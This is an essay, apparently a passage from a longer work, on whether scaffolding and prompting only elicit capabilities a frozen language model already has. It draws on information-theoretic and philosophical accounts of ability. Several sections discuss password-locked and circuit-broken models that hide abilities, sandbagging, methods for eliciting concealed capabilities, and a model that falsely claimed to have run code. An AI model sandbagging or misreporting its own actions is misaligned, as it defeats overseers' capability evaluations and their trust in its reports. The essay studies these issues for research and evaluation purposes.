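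This is the orthodox analysis taken to its limit, and it attributes too much to the model. The model only applies one of 1,857 fixed rules at each step, which a printed table could do as well. The program and its data are in the string, and a surrounding loop feeds the model two symbols at a time and stores what it returns. Lewandowski and colleagues found that untrained networks could apply the rules too, but instead of a prompt these needed a learned codebook that translates the symbols into and out of the network. They conclude that training makes a model more "programmable", meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that works, without increasing what the model can compute. That may be right about computation in principle, but most people who ask what a model is capable of want to know how a trained model differs from an untrained one, and on this account the trained one is only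 easier to use.

### Prompting an untrained network

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prompt a network that has not been trained. They use a soft prompt, a list of vectors fed directly into the network where word vectors would normally go. These vectors can take any values and needn't correspond to words. The network has a single attention layer, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, and it takes in a point and returns a number.

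Suppose the aim is to make this network return the height of the ground at any point on a map. The construction begins by measuring the height, yᵢ, at n sample points, xᵢ. A standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, then estimates the height at a new point x by averaging the measured heights, with nearer points counting for more. The weight on the i-th measurement is proportional to

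exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²),

where h controls how fast a measurement's influence fades with distance. An attention layer also computes an average with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai therefore choose one prompt vector for each measurement, so that the layer gives it the weight that the estimator would and reads yᵢ from it. Finding each vector means solving a set of linear equations. In the basic version there are two more equations than the point has coordinates, and the vector has at least that many entries to adjust. A solution exists as long as the equations are independent, which with random normal weights they are with probability 1. A constant added to the prompt's attention scores makes the new point's own contribution to the average negligible.

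The result covers every function that is Hölder continuous on a suitable bounded surface, which means roughly that its value can't jump between neighbouring points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors, d is the dimension of the surface, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. For a function on a map, where d = 2, with α = 1, this is n^(−1/2), so cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many prompt vectors.

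The prompt contains all the measured heights, and the network only averages them, though the same prompt works for every point on the map and so isn't a list of answers. With a different prompt, the same random network would return rainfall or house prices. Anyone who counts soft prompts and holds that a model has whatever some prompt can draw out must say that the network already had all of these abilities when its weights were random numbers. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) reach a similarly general conclusion about GPT-style transformers. For almost any setting of the weights, every output has some input that produces it, though they add that finding the input may not be feasible.

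### A prompt that contains the answer

Prompts made of ordinary words can also contain a solution, so limiting the view to them would exclude the soft prompts and the codebooks without solving the problem. Suppose a prompt contains the record-breaking program for packing circles and asks the model to repeat it. If the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999, it reproduces a 200-token program 98% of the time. Without the program in its prompt, a model might have only the 6 in 10^61 chance worked out earlier. The orthodox analysis requires only that a suitable prompt exists, even if nobody is able to write it. It therefore implies that the model could produce the program before anyone had discovered it.

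The same trick works for whole classes of tasks. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function that turns a question into an input for the model. One such function looks up the correct answer and asks the model to repeat it. On this view, any model that copies well has every ability whose answers fit into its prompt. Harding and Sharadin call such conditions "gerrymandered" and exclude them with the fourth definition, which requires the model's output to be directed at the task. The alternative is to keep the orthodox analysis and restrict which prompts count.

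### Prompts shorter than the answer

A prompt that quotes an answer is longer than the answer, so it can be excluded by counting only shorter prompts. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* to detect text that a model has memorised, mainly with copyright in mind. An earlier definition counted a training text as memorised if some prompt could produce it. They objected that the prompt might contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. Their adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly. In their experiments, a text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. They search for short prompts by starting with five random tokens and improving them with GCG. After a success, they try again with one token fewer,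 and after a failure, with five more.

They tested the rule on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. A version with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. For 100 random strings of tokens, and for sentences from news articles published after the training data was collected, they found no prompt that was shorter than the text it produced. Counting explains the result for random strings. With greedy decoding, each prompt produces one text, and if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many texts of a given length as there are shorter prompts. Almost all random strings therefore have no shorter prompt that produces them.

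The rule is less reliable for ordinary text, which is more predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives two counterexamples, in which optimised prompts of 22 and 14 tokens produce longer texts that were not in the training data. A test of memorisation based on the rule would count these as false positives. One of the prompts reuses some of the main words of its target, which the ratio does not prevent. This matters for tests of ability too, because a short prompt can supply the distinctive part of an answer and leave the model to fill in the rest. For example, a 200-token packing program might consist of one clever line surrounded by routine code, and a 20-token prompt could contain that line.

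The rule also excludes too much. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a two-digit number, which is shorter than any statement of the problem, so no prompt that the rule allows could state the problem.

### One prompt for every instance

Another rule requires the same wording for every instance of a task, with only the question changing. It allows an instruction to think step by step and excludes a strategy that looks up each answer. But it also allows the prompts of Qiu and colleagues and of Hsu and Lai, which stay the same whatever the input. Under this rule, a prompt can contain a complete algorithm, or a thousand sample answers for the network to average. If the task is a fixed test of 100 questions, the prompt can even list all 100 answers. And the rule excludes nothing when the task has only one instance, such as beating a packing record.

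### Prompts written without knowing the answer

Requiring that the prompt's writer not know the answer seems more promising. This excludes the request to repeat a known program, even when there is only one instance. It also excludes the prompts found by Bhargava and colleagues and by Schwarzschild and colleagues, since both teams chose a target first and then searched for a prompt that would produce it.

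The rule still allows prompts written by people who know the method. Someone can explain long multiplication without knowing what 4,817 times 2,953 is, and a model that gets the product right may only be following the explanation in the prompt. A defender of the view might accept this and say that the model has the ability to follow instructions, which is real but different from knowing how to multiply.

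A more basic objection to using the rule as a definition is that what a model already has can't depend on whether the prompt's writer knew the answer. If two people wrote exactly the same prompt, one knowing the answer and the other guessing, the model would receive the same tokens and compute the same function. The rule is better understood as a precaution in experiments, like keeping doctors in a drug trial from knowing who received the drug.

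### Prompts that a realistic search could find

Finally, one could count only prompts that someone could find with a reasonable amount of effort. The Falcon models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10^48 different ten-token prompts, so a good prompt may exist without being of use to anybody. This rule suits people who test models for dangerous abilities, because they need to know what users are likely to discover. However, it depends on a search budget, which is as arbitrary as the number of attempts in pass@k, and on the feedback the search receives. Lewandowski and colleagues, for example, found their system prompt using feedback on which rules the model had applied wrongly.

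A bigger difficulty is that the search may supply the entire solution. Imagine a model that can only copy, and a search through prompts of the form "repeat this program", with an evaluator scoring the results. This is a search through programs. If an ordinary program search could find an excellent packing overnight, this one could find the corresponding prompt in about the same time, and the copying model would count as able to pack circles. One could credit a model only if the search goes faster with it than with a copier, but that requires measuring how much the search and the prompt contribute, as the third definition does.

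These rules give different results for a scaffold that improves a packing program overnight. By morning, its prompt contains a program that is nearly good enough to beat the record. The scaffold assembled that prompt through a realistic search, before anyone knew the record-breaking program, so the prompt is admissible under the two rules that require these things. It fails the length rule, because a prompt that includes a whole program is about as long as the program the model has to write. Even if the prompt is admissible, only one edit in fifty improves the program, and the orthodox analysis requires reliable success. To say that the model could already break the record, a defender would have to count a batch of many attempts as a single performance, or point to a prompt that leads to the record nearly every time. Such a prompt would probably have to contain most of the improvement.

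## The view that a capability is latent when little has to be added

The third definition of what a frozen model already has treats latency as a matter of degree. The less information, training or labour people have to add before a capability shows, the more latent it was. A prompt that quotes a finished program adds almost the entire solution, while an instruction to think step by step adds almost nothing.

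Bits are the most exact measure of how much has to be added. If a model gives an output a probability of p, making that output certain takes log₂(1/p) bits of information. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is therefore 10 bits away. The 200-token program discussed earlier, with a mean token probability of 0.5, is 200 bits away, while for UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random, it is about 3,120 bits away. Both models have the program in their support, but UNIFORM requires more than fifteen times as much added information. A prompt that contains the whole program adds so much information that repeating the program is almost no evidence of a latent capability. Counting bits therefore deals with the worst counterexamples to the first two definitions.

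### Training a handful of weights

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model, and if a tiny change to the weights makes the copy succeed, they infer that the original already had most of what it needed. Fine-tuning serves here as a test of the original model, not as a form of scaffolding, because it changes the weights.

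Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues applied this idea in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained a few randomly chosen weights, or parameters, and left the rest frozen. They then asked how much of the possible improvement this had achieved:

share recovered = (score after limited training − original score) / (score after full training − original score).

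Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds on what a model needs, because a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer. The share recovered fits a logistic curve in the number of parameters trained, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

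Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a still smaller change. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W in the network with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many matrices can share the same ones, so a few numbers can shift the whole network slightly. With 13 trained numbers and reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, the set of school-level problems. With 120 numbers it reached 95%.

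The thirteen trained parameters take up 26 bytes, too little space to hold a course in arithmetic, which is strong evidence that the original model already had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by giving longer answers. The size of the gain is less certain. They also quote another team's score of 88.2% for the same model on the same problems before this training, which would make the gain much smaller. They add that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well.

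The same small addition can also affect models very differently. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), training on 29 written-out solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave a 32-billion-parameter model substantial reasoning performance. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The training examples were the same, so the difference came from the models, but the largest may have learned faster rather than already having the ability.

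### Abilities that researchers hid

Models with a deliberately hidden ability, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, let researchers check whether needing only a small change is good evidence that an ability was latent. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter one, so someone testing it without the password would have concluded that it could hardly program. Putting worked examples in the prompt didn't help the password-locked models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

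Fine-tuning without the password usually recovered the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programs, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject could also recover performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, with a checker but no good demonstrations. This recovered most of the programming ability in some models, but it failed when the locked behaviour was so poor that the model almost never produced a correct answer. Sun and colleagues had the same trouble with their Manufactoria puzzles, but the password-locked models certainly had the ability. A training run that fails for lack of early success therefore doesn't show that an ability is absent.

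*The Elicitation Game* added a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, which diverts a model's internal activity from its usual course. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions but failed against this lock on a programming task, where only fine-tuning recovered the ability.

These experiments show that an ability already present often needs little to bring it out, but not that every ability that needs little was already present. They may also make elicitation look too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to bring out. In a toy experiment, models that they had locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning rather than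 an installed password.

### Changing the activity inside a model

Researchers can also bypass the prompt and alter a network's internal activity while it runs. Park, Okawa and colleagues did this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained the generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. For part of the training, the ordinary prompt produced the wrong images but changing the internal activity produced the right ones. The prompt began to work only later. A researcher who tested only with the prompt would have dated the ability too late, however many images they sampled.

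Park and colleagues used tiny generators and images only 32 pixels across, and they hypothesize that the result extends to large models. An intervention also adds something of its own, and if it sets the colour and the size separately, it may do part of the combining.

*The Elicitation Game* found that activation steering, which pushes internal activity in a chosen direction, did not unlock hidden abilities in language models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) overturned much of that result with a method that sets the activity at selected places to the level found in an honest reference. On multiple-choice questions, the method did as well as fine-tuning for eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but it recovered nothing from circuit-broken models.

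*Activation Flow* (2026) builds a similar intervention from the locked model's own activity and a few correct answers. With 40 answers, the average score of six locked models on easy four-choice science questions rose from 5% to 85%, while fine-tuning reached 88%. Forty answers with four options each carry at most 80 bits, and the weights never changed, so the improvement seems to have come from the frozen models. The starting score was also well below the 25% expected from guessing. Unless the locked models were failing to give valid answers, they must have used some knowledge of the right ones to avoid them so consistently.

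### Telling elicitation from teaching

Counting examples is a crude way to measure what training adds, since some examples tell a model nothing new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Before each training example, they record how surprising the correct answer is to the model, which is log₂(1/p) if the model gives it a probability of p. They add up these costs over all n examples, then subtract what n new examples would cost the fully trained model:

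excess description length = total cost during training − n × average cost of a new example after training.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-choice questions, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode. After five examples its predictions improve, and each later answer takes 0.5 bits. The total for 100 examples is 57.5 bits. The trained model would need 50 bits for the same answers, so it has absorbed 7.5 bits. If it had needed 1,000 examples before improving, it would have absorbed 1,500 bits. If the answers are random, it absorbs about zero bits by this measure, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

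Donoway and colleagues expect each additional training example to contribute less than the one before when training elicits an ability. When training teaches an ability, the contribution per example may rise at first, because the model has to see several parts of the task before they become useful together. In their experiments, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because they changed what the model already had and found that less had to be added. *Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, likewise reports that a few bits in one example can be enough for elicitation, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more.

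Another way to separate latent capability from new learning is to train without correct answers. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own predictions after making them logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, this recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from training on correct answers. With about 30,000 examples, training on correct answers had a larger advantage. The post's explanation is that larger training runs probably teach the model something new, which fits the idea that the first part of the improvement came from latent capability and the rest did not.

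### How much selection adds

A scaffold can add information without training the model. Suppose it draws n independent samples and keeps the one an evaluator scores best. The evaluator affects the result only by determining which sample is kept, so it adds at most log₂ n bits.

Probabilities give the same limit. A scaffold can keep an output only if it appears among the n samples. If each sample has a probability p of being that output, the chance that it appears is at most np. Selection therefore multiplies the output's probability by at most n, a gain of at most log₂ n bits. For two million samples this is about 21 bits, less than the 24 bits that a three-letter word takes up in a text file.

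Choosing the best of two million samples adds at most about 21 bits of information, so if that sample breaks a record, nearly all of the result came from the model and its original prompt. Selection on this scale isn't enough when the model is far from a solution. If the only program that would work is 200 bits away, 21 bits leave the search 179 bits short, and it will almost certainly fail. Each further bit requires twice as many samples.

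This limit no longer holds when the evaluator's verdicts affect later prompts. If a scaffold draws n edits, puts the best one into the next prompt and repeats this for R rounds, each round can add log₂ n bits, so the total can reach R log₂ n. Two million samples can therefore add almost 11,000 bits if they are split into 1,000 rounds of 2,000, or a million bits if they are split into a million rounds of two.

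In the packing example, selecting the one edit in fifty that improves the program takes about 5.6 bits. If the record requires 100 improvements in a row, the evaluator can supply about 560 bits over roughly 5,000 edits. Without selection, the chance of 100 improvements in a row would be about 1 in 10^170.

If the finished program was 200 bits away under the original prompt, 560 bits would be more than enough to specify it. This doesn't prove that the evaluator supplied the solution, because the 560 bits are an upper limit and some of them may concern details that later edits remove. The evaluator's contribution also has to survive in the stored programs, since the weights don't change. Still, selection in a loop can't be dismissed as adding too little to matter. The count also leaves out whatever people wrote into the first prompt, which may be the largest addition.

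### Where to draw the line

None of these measurements shows where an ability stops being latent, so a limit of 100 trained parameters is no more natural than one of 1,000. The midpoint of a logistic curve marks half of the improvement and has no special connection with what the model had before.

Donoway and colleagues offer the best candidate for a natural boundary. They found that training a small set of parameters starts to work worse than full training once the information to be absorbed exceeds a certain amount per parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. The gap is large, but they present it as an observation and say its theoretical basis is still unknown. They also show that excess description length depends on the training method, so it isn't a property of the frozen model alone.

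Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make comparisons instead of setting a fixed boundary. They look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations, so they are studying tendencies more than abilities. They train a fraction of the available parameters on examples of a behaviour, then divide the resulting score by the score after training all the available parameters. One Qwen model was known to sometimes claim falsely that it had run code. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for this behaviour. It produced 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

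Training all the parameters made the difference disappear, because the model could then learn any of the behaviours, while training too few taught it nothing. The useful range of trained parameters varied between experiments, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. Their results support a claim that one behaviour was more latent than another, but don't give a figure below which a behaviour counts as already there.

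A defender can fairly reply that many useful words lack a sharp boundary. People can tell deep water from shallow without agreeing on where one becomes the other. But this reply requires changing the claim "scaffolding only elicits" to "the scaffold added little compared with the model", which could be true of one scaffold and false of another.

### When the measures disagree

If parameters, bits and hours of work always ranked cases in the same order, it would hardly matter which one people used. They often don't. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on two locked versions of the same Mistral model. These are the accuracies after each method:

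| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |

Someone who tried only worked examples would conclude that the ability was easier to bring out in the password-locked model, while someone who tried only fine-tuning would conclude the opposite. The fine-tuning result for the password-locked model varied widely between runs, but the contrast for worked examples is large. The results also show that a bigger intervention isn't always more effective, since changing every weight can recover less of the ability than a short prompt does.

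The number of examples can also be a misleading measure of how much was added. Greenblatt and colleagues needed one demonstration for programming and hundreds for MMLU, but each MMLU answer is one of four letters and carries at most 2 bits. Three hundred answers carry at most 600 bits, as much as a 300-token program if each token carries 2 bits, so the two abilities may have been about equally latent.

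Another problem is that the size of a change does not measure the effort needed to find it. Morris and colleagues changed a model using 13 numbers that fit into 208 bits, but finding them took up to 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions instead, the model reached only 83%.

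A password that unlocks an ability can contain little information and still take a lot of work to find. Eight random lower-case letters contain only about 38 bits, but there are 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than six years. Someone with one good demonstration and access to the weights might unlock the same ability in minutes by fine-tuning. For a company that wants to know what its users could discover, the amount of work matters more than the number of bits, and it depends on the tools those users have. Fine-tuning can also miss abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task best with inhuman strategies, which training on human demonstrations would not bring out.

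### Hints and new knowledge

A small addition can also be entirely new. Whether it is raining in Lagos at this moment is one bit of information, and a frozen model can't have it in its weights. If someone gives the model that bit, it will answer correctly, but the answer was not already latent in the model.

A natural reply is to compare the size of the addition with the size of the improvement. News about the weather corrects one answer. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues added improved answers to problems the model had not trained on, and to far more problems than 26 bytes could store answers for. Most of what produces such wide effects must already have been in the model. The small size of the change also answers part of the worry about fast learners. However much a model could learn from 29 long solutions, a 26-byte change can store at most 208 bits of it.

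Hints are a harder case. A mathematician who has been stuck on a proof for a month may finish it the same afternoon if a colleague tells her which of 1,000 known methods to use. The hint gives her about 10 bits of information. One can say that she could already prove the theorem, since she did all the remaining work, or that she couldn't, since choosing the method was the difficult part and she couldn't do it herself.

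Donoway and colleagues favour the first description for language models. They argue that when a model already has several competing ways to respond, one example may be enough to select among them. They add that a single label can provide many bits about the underlying rule. This is true of a surprising label, since an answer predicted by only one of 1,024 equally likely rules carries 10 bits. It can't be true on average, as they also suggest, because the average information a label gives about a rule can't exceed the label's entropy. Their account also assumes that the right rule is among those the model considers and that the model could apply it. A model can meet both conditions and still be unable to find the rule, just as the mathematician could not find her method.

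If an ability covers many tasks, one can give the model the hint once and test whether it then succeeds on new tasks without further help. If it does, the hint probably unlocked something general. This test can't be applied to a packing record, because the record is a single result. The scaffold may have supplied a few bits at each step, and those bits may have settled exactly the choices that made the problem hard.

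## The view that a capability is reliable success at a task the model is directed at

Under the fourth definition, a frozen model has a capability if its output reliably succeeds at a task whenever that output is directed at the task. Lucky guesses and copied answers don't show that a model has a capability, just as they don't show that a person has an ability. Harding and Sharadin adapted the idea from a long philosophical debate about what it means to say that a person can do something.

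### What philosophers say about ability

The best-known answer is the conditional analysis, which has roots in David Hume's work. On this analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This fits most everyday abilities. For example, the people who can swim are the ones who would swim if they tried.

There are also counterexamples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses several. In one, from Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so he meets the condition, but he lacks the ability because the aversion stops him from choosing to and he is unable to touch one.

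The philosopher Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, gave an example of the opposite kind. He misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green or if he had tried, since he did try. Abilities, he wrote, are "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion", so a single failure doesn't show that someone lacks one.

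A single success may not show much either. Anthony Kenny denied that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime, and can't do it again, has the ability to hit it. Austin, however, had remarked in passing that in ordinary English, if someone does something, it follows that he has the ability to do it.

Part of this disagreement disappears when one separates general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racket, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires being in a position to serve then and there. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He argues that if she hits it at 3 pm, she was able to hit it then. But one hit doesn't show that she can hit bullseyes in general.

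People who ask what a frozen model can do usually mean a general ability. Jaster proposed in 2020 that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This allows for a skilled golfer missing a putt or an unskilled darts player hitting the bullseye by luck, but it doesn't specify how high the proportion must be.

### Harding and Sharadin's definition

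Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of what models can do. More reliable success should be stronger evidence of a capability, which is why nobody treats the theorems UNIFORM might output as evidence that it can prove them. The account should distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the model does on a particular occasion. It should also not count coincidental success as a capability.

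Success that depends on coincidence can look like ability. Suppose Kevin seems to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised every vase in the test, or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. Models do similar things. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but researchers found that it relied heavily on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when they built examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

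To meet all three requirements, Harding and Sharadin propose the conditional analysis of model abilities. On this analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds, across the task's questions, when that output is best explained by the model's being directed at the task.

The orthodox analysis also requires reliable success in some background conditions, but it lacks the "if" clause. Harding and Sharadin call an output that meets this clause a case of "trying", without implying that the model has intentions. Some philosophers would object to the word "ability" here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for agents. Harding and Sharadin reply that people already talk this way about things that aren't agents, as when a biologist writes that an enzyme is not able to digest a certain protein.

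### How to tell what an output is directed at

Under their behavioural test, an output is directed at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is the right sum. A tester then changes 23 to 24 and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. A model that was adding would now reply 58, but this one still replies 57, so its output was not directed at addition. The tester can also check whether the model was repeating the number in the instruction. If it was, changing that number should change the reply, but replacing "output" with "say" should not.

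The second part of the test is necessary because some outputs change whatever the tester does. Suppose the instruction is to give a random number between 50 and 60, and the model again happens to reply 57. Changing 23 to 24 will probably change the reply, as it would if the model were adding. But so will replacing the plus sign with the word "plus", which doesn't change the sum. If the model picks evenly among the 11 whole numbers, it has a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 after one rewording and a 1 in 121 chance of repeating it both times after two.

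An output can show that a model is directed at a task and still be wrong. A model that answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however the tester words the questions, is directed at addition but is bad at it. Such wrong answers count against the model having the capability, while a refusal or a change of subject doesn't.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

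1. Decide what counts as the task and as success, and generate many questions. For addition, these might be pairs of two-digit numbers, with success defined as giving the sum.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and decoding methods.
3. Put every question to the model under each set of conditions and record the outputs.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away those that aren't.
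5. Work out how often the remaining outputs succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability, and if there is no such set, it doesn't.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums, answers 400 with a remark about calculators, and attempts the other 600, getting 588 right. Its score would be 58.8% on an ordinary test but 98% under the protocol, which excludes the remarks. If the model had attempted only six sums and got them all right, its score would be 100%, but that would be weak evidence of the capability, particularly if those six were easy. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. A negative result is also provisional, since no tester can try every possible set of conditions.

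Separating attempts from successes helps explain why different techniques raise scores. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas chain-of-thought prompting makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Safety training, by contrast, usually makes a model less likely to attempt a harmful task but leaves it about as good at the task when it does try.

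The test can't reliably detect a model that hides an ability. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained imitated a weaker model's answers. Those answers would presumably change with the task but not with the wording of the prompt, so a tester would count them as genuine attempts that failed. Under the definition, the model still has the capability, because it succeeds when the prompt contains the password, but a tester without the password would conclude that it doesn't.

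### What the definition excludes

Random success no longer counts, since UNIFORM's outputs change whether or not the task does. But read literally, the definition would seem to give every capability to a model that never tries, because the claim that a model succeeds whenever its output is directed at a task can't be false if its output never is. Harding and Sharadin discuss this difficulty for a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt makes it try to produce hate speech. As with the man and the red sweets, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though one would want to say that the training had removed the ability.

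They mention a repair that other philosophers proposed in 2017, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that the model will perform the action. The repair excludes UNIFORM, but it also brings back the sampling view's question of how probable something has to be before it counts.

Answers planted in the prompt no longer count either, provided that the tester edits the question in the finished prompt and leaves the planted answer alone. If the tester instead gives a new question to a prompting strategy that looks up each sum and plants the answer, the planted answer changes too, and the model's output changes just as it would if the model were adding.

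A prompt that contains a method is harder to exclude. If the prompt sets out a sorting program step by step, a model that follows the steps will give a different output for a different list and the same output after a rewording, so it passes the behavioural test for sorting. A tester could put a mistake into the program and see whether the model still sorts the list correctly or carries the mistake through. But the result shows whether the model is sorting only if changing the program counts as changing the wording and not the task, and the definition doesn't determine whether it does.

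The test also works better for arithmetic than for tasks that require invention. A model that samples its tokens will usually write two different packing programs for the same request, so its output changes even when the request isn't reworded. The tester has to compare something less exact, such as whether both programs pack circles and how well they score. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test is coarse. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may change the task, and they expect that testers will sometimes have to look inside the model.

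### When failure doesn't show a lack of ability

Recent work has focused on the distinction between competence and performance. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's failure on some variation of a task is grounds for inferring that it lacks a mental capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity.

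Their example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which language models were known for getting wrong. The tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the individual letters. The failure is then more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. They cite Millière and Rathkopf (2024) for other possible causes, including extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. People fail in comparable ways. Many will say Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know the story is about Noah.

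Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that success, like failure, is uncertain evidence of what a model can do, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They recommend combining carefully controlled tests with experiments on the model's internal activity. To test grammar, for example, researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". A model that simply matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". In another experiment, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its verbs agreed with their subjects less often. This is strong evidence that the model was using that information and not some other cue.

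When a scaffold removes an obstacle that has little to do with the ability, the distinction supports the claim that the scaffold only elicits the ability. For example, the model still has to count the letters of "strawberry" if a scaffold puts spaces between them, but if the scaffold calls a program to count them, the ability is the program's. To apply this defence to the packing record, someone would have to identify the obstacle that stops the model from writing the record-breaking program when asked. Needing an evaluator to tell good programs from bad ones doesn't look like an obstacle of this kind, since telling them apart is a large part of finding a good one.

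### Discoveries that happen once

Suppose the packing scaffold runs for 20 nights and breaks the record on one of them. Neither the model nor the whole system breaks the record reliably. Many human achievements aren't reliable successes either. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem once, after years of work, and nobody concludes that he was unable to prove it. A discovery can't even be repeated in the ordinary sense, because a second run that finds the same program only equals the record. Requiring reliability therefore seems to imply that people who make discoveries are incapable of making them.

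Harding and Sharadin come close to this problem when they list scientific and mathematical discovery among capabilities that are "benchmark-resistant", meaning unsuitable for any test that researchers fix in advance. Their reason is that most people lack such capabilities and understand them poorly. Packing circles is easier to test than most discoveries, because the evaluator can score any program. A single record doesn't show a general ability, but researchers could test for one by asking for packings of 30 circles, 31 circles and so on. If the system broke the record for 20 of 30 sizes, that would be good evidence of a general ability.

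A single success can still be strong evidence of a capability if luck is a poor explanation for it. Nobody writes a long, correct proof by accident, though anyone who can hit a dartboard will sometimes hit the bullseye. But a model in a scaffold may have succeeded because it made many modest attempts and the evaluator kept the good ones. This selection can make an otherwise hopelessly unlikely run of improvements achievable. In that case, luck alone wouldn't explain the success, but the success wouldn't establish that the model could have managed without the evaluator.

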